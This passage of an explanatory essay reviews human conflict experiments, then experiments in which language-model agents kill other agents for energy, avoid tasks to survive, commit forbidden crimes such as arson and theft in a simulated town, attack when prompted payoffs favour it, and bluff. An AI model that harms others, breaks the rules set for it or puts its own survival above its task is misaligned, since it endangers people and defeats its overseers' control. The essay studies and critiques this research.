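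Smith and colleagues (2009) let participants in a similar game talk and form groups that pooled their weapons. They were testing Robert Nozick's argument that people without a state would form associations for protection, one of which would eventually dominate the rest. Forming groups had no significant effect on how much money people wasted, but there were few sessions and the results varied widely.

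Power did concentrate in a game by Akerlof, Li and Yeo, in which people competed for positions that brought in income. The researchers were interested in patronage, as practised by the Medici in Florence and Tammany Hall in New York. The winners, whom they call "lords", stayed ahead by giving other players some of their income in return for not competing against them, rather than by taking everything the others had. When the rules prevented such gifts, power no longer built up in the same way.

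### How participants made peace

In *On the escalation and de-escalation of conflict* (2014), Lacomba, Lagos and colleagues let people face the same opponents repeatedly. Fighting fell considerably because some groups stopped altogether, often after heavy fighting at the start. To reach peace, players had to leave themselves open to attack and decline to take a defeated opponent's resources. These were believable signals of peaceful intent because they meant risking a loss or giving up a gain.

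In one version, where players did not meet repeatedly, defeated players could destroy their own resources before the winner took them. This option could reduce spending on fighting and leave people better off overall. It resembles the case where the weaker side makes conquest less worthwhile to keep more in a settlement, except that here people had real money to lose.

Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) ran an experiment on preventive war. In each of two stages, a rising side made an offer and a declining side chose whether to accept it or fight. Between the stages, the rising side's odds of winning a fight improved. People fought fewer preventive wars when this shift was small and when the rising side could commit to its later offer, as Fearon's and Powell's theories predict. Communication and repeated play also reduced the number of wars. High costs of fighting almost eliminated them if the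 rising side's first offer was generous enough.

These findings support the idea that a commitment problem can cause a war between people who would both prefer a deal. They are weaker evidence about an opponent who can end the game for good, because a player who left himself open to attack in the experiment by Lacomba and colleagues risked losing some money and could try again in the next round.

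In *Competition or Collusion*, Wilson describes an experiment in which some participants played peasants, who produced goods, and others played elites, who could demand tribute. The elites fought one another much more when they had access to more of the peasants, and extracted markedly more tribute when their access was limited. This fits Thompson's argument that competition limits what the strong can take from the weak, but the superintelligences in his argument compete only by offering people better terms. The elites also used violence, which in the real world could kill the peasants caught between them.

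### Language models with little energy left

Some experiments let language models kill simulated agents. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) had models control agents on a 30-by-30 grid. The simulation resembles Sugarscape, a well-known 1996 computer model in which simple agents compete for food. An agent uses 1 unit of energy to stay still and 2 to move, gains 50 by reaching food, and dies when it runs out of energy. It can share energy, spend 150 units to reproduce, or kill another agent and take its energy.

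The prompt gave the agents no goal. It described the rules, including that an agent could "attack and kill other agents in your local view to get their energy". At every step, each agent was asked for its thoughts and feelings, its next move and, optionally, a target to attack.

When food was plentiful, agents shared and reproduced without being told to. Over 1,000 steps, agents running on GPT-4o shared often and attacked occasionally. Those running on Gemini 2.5 Flash attacked more when they shared less. Those running on GPT-4.1 mini often tried to reproduce and rarely shared.

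Masumori and Ikegami then placed two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food. In another test, they told an agent to fetch treasure within 20 steps and warned that the only route crossed a poison zone, where it would "die soon". The percentages are based on six trials per model in each setting.

| Model | Attacked the other agent | Attacked when told it was a game | Shared energy | Went through the poison |
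|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% | 0% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% | 83% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 83% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 17% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 33% |

*The sharing column is for trials without the sentence about a game.*

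One attacker sent its victim the message "Apologies, but I need energy to survive. Initiating attack." But five of the eight models never attacked. The abstract is misleading in attributing attack rates above 80% to "the strongest models", because only GPT-4o attacked that often. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, both newer, never attacked.

Killing did not save the attacker either, because there was no food on the grid. An agent with 20 units of energy could survive about 20 steps by keeping still, and taking the other agent's energy would add about 20 more. The agents did not know that no food would come, so attacking might still have been a reasonable gamble for one that wanted to live. But the prompt gave them no goal, so there is no utility function against which to judge whether killing was optimal.

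When the prompt included the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game", GPT-4o attacked in one trial out of six instead of five. Masumori and Ikegami take this as a sign that its earlier aggression reflected a real survival instinct. A simpler explanation is that the model continued whatever kind of story the prompt seemed to begin. The drop itself is also uncertain, because with so few trials a fall that large would happen by chance about one time in 25. Masumori and Ikegami found that softer wording, such as "attack" without "kill", gave similar results, but every version told the agents that attacking was an option.

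The poison test is also hard to interpret. Three models that always fetched the treasure by a safe route went for it in only a third of trials when they had to cross poison. Masumori and Ikegami interpret this as self-preservation overriding the task. However, three other models that always entered the poison got only about 7 squares north on average, about half as far as on the safe route, so they probably died before reaching the treasure. An agent that cared only about the treasure would therefore have had little reason to go in.

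The two tests do not point to a single survival instinct. Gemini 2.5 Pro killed for energy in half its trials but always walked into the poison when told to. Claude 3.5 Haiku usually avoided the poison but never attacked, and it gave energy away in five out of six trials.

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) tested five agents that shared a fishery and could propose and vote on laws. When there were enough fish for everyone, self-government raised the chance that the whole community survived by 22.5 percentage points. This advantage disappeared when fishing could not support all five. Agents sacrificed others and themselves while voicing ethical concerns, and a single sentence in the prompt affected how readily they did so. They were much less willing to exile anyone when they had some resources in reserve.

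### Fifteen days in a simulated town

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) gave newer models more time and many more options. It had five simulated towns with ten agents each, over 40 places to visit and more than 120 tools. Agents could punch one another, steal and commit arson, although the town's constitution, the prompt and the tool descriptions all forbade these acts. An agent died if it ran out of energy or if the town voted to remove it.

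| Model running the agents | Crimes | Alive after 15 days |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | None | 10 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Many, rising throughout | 10 |
| A mixture of all four | Rose quickly, then levelled off | 3 |
| GPT-5-mini | Few | 0 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | Many, until all the agents died within four days | 0 |

These are results from one representative run of each town. Akkil and colleagues ran each several times and found the same broad pattern.

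Violence was a poor predictor of survival. The Gemini agents fought and burned buildings for 15 days without losing anyone, while the GPT-5-mini agents committed few crimes and all died. The GPT-5-mini agents did not coordinate and never voted, whereas the Claude agents cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% of them in favour.

The agents in the Claude town committed no crimes, which shows that they obeyed a rule but not that crime would have been unprofitable. The same models behaved differently in the mixed town than they did among copies of themselves, which makes it harder to treat peacefulness as a fixed property of a model. A developer who tested a model only with its own copies could therefore misjudge how it would act among other models.

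### When the prompt makes attack the best outcome

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) comes closer to testing whether models attack when it is in their interest. Two agents repeatedly choose between attacking and doing nothing, and the game ends as soon as either attacks. The prompt ranks the outcomes as in the prisoner's dilemma between humans and AIs, so an agent does best by attacking while the other does nothing. GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini each played every version 20 times, for 320 games in total.

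| Version | Games that ended in war |
|---|---|
| Two agents, unknown number of rounds | 65% |
| Two agents that can send messages | 42.5% |
| Three agents | 81.3% |
| Two agents that know there are 10 rounds | 100% |

In the basic version, nearly all the wars began in the first round. As with Fearon's gunslingers, the victim of a surprise attack got no chance to retaliate. A known final round added to the incentive to attack. In round 10 there is no future peace to protect, so both sides should attack then. If both expect that, they have no reason to wait in round 9 either, and the same reasoning leads back to round 1. The models did not follow this reasoning perfectly and kept the peace for 1.7 rounds on average before fighting.

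Human participants played for money, but these models' motive came from a sentence stating which outcome was best. The experiment therefore shows that models will often attack when given such a motive, and that the structure of the game affects how often, but not that they would have the motive outside the game. Mutual peace ranked second, so a patient agent could reasonably have preferred many peaceful rounds to one successful attack. The prompt didn't give the payoffs as numbers, so we cannot calculate which was optimal.

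Messages reduced war even though nothing forced the agents to keep their word. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) suggests why such messages might deserve some trust. Language models competed for resources in a game where they could attack one another and announced their plans before acting. When the rules allowed lying, the models often bluffed or named one target and attacked another. But in about 18,700 pairs of announcements and actions, they almost never promised peace and then attacked.
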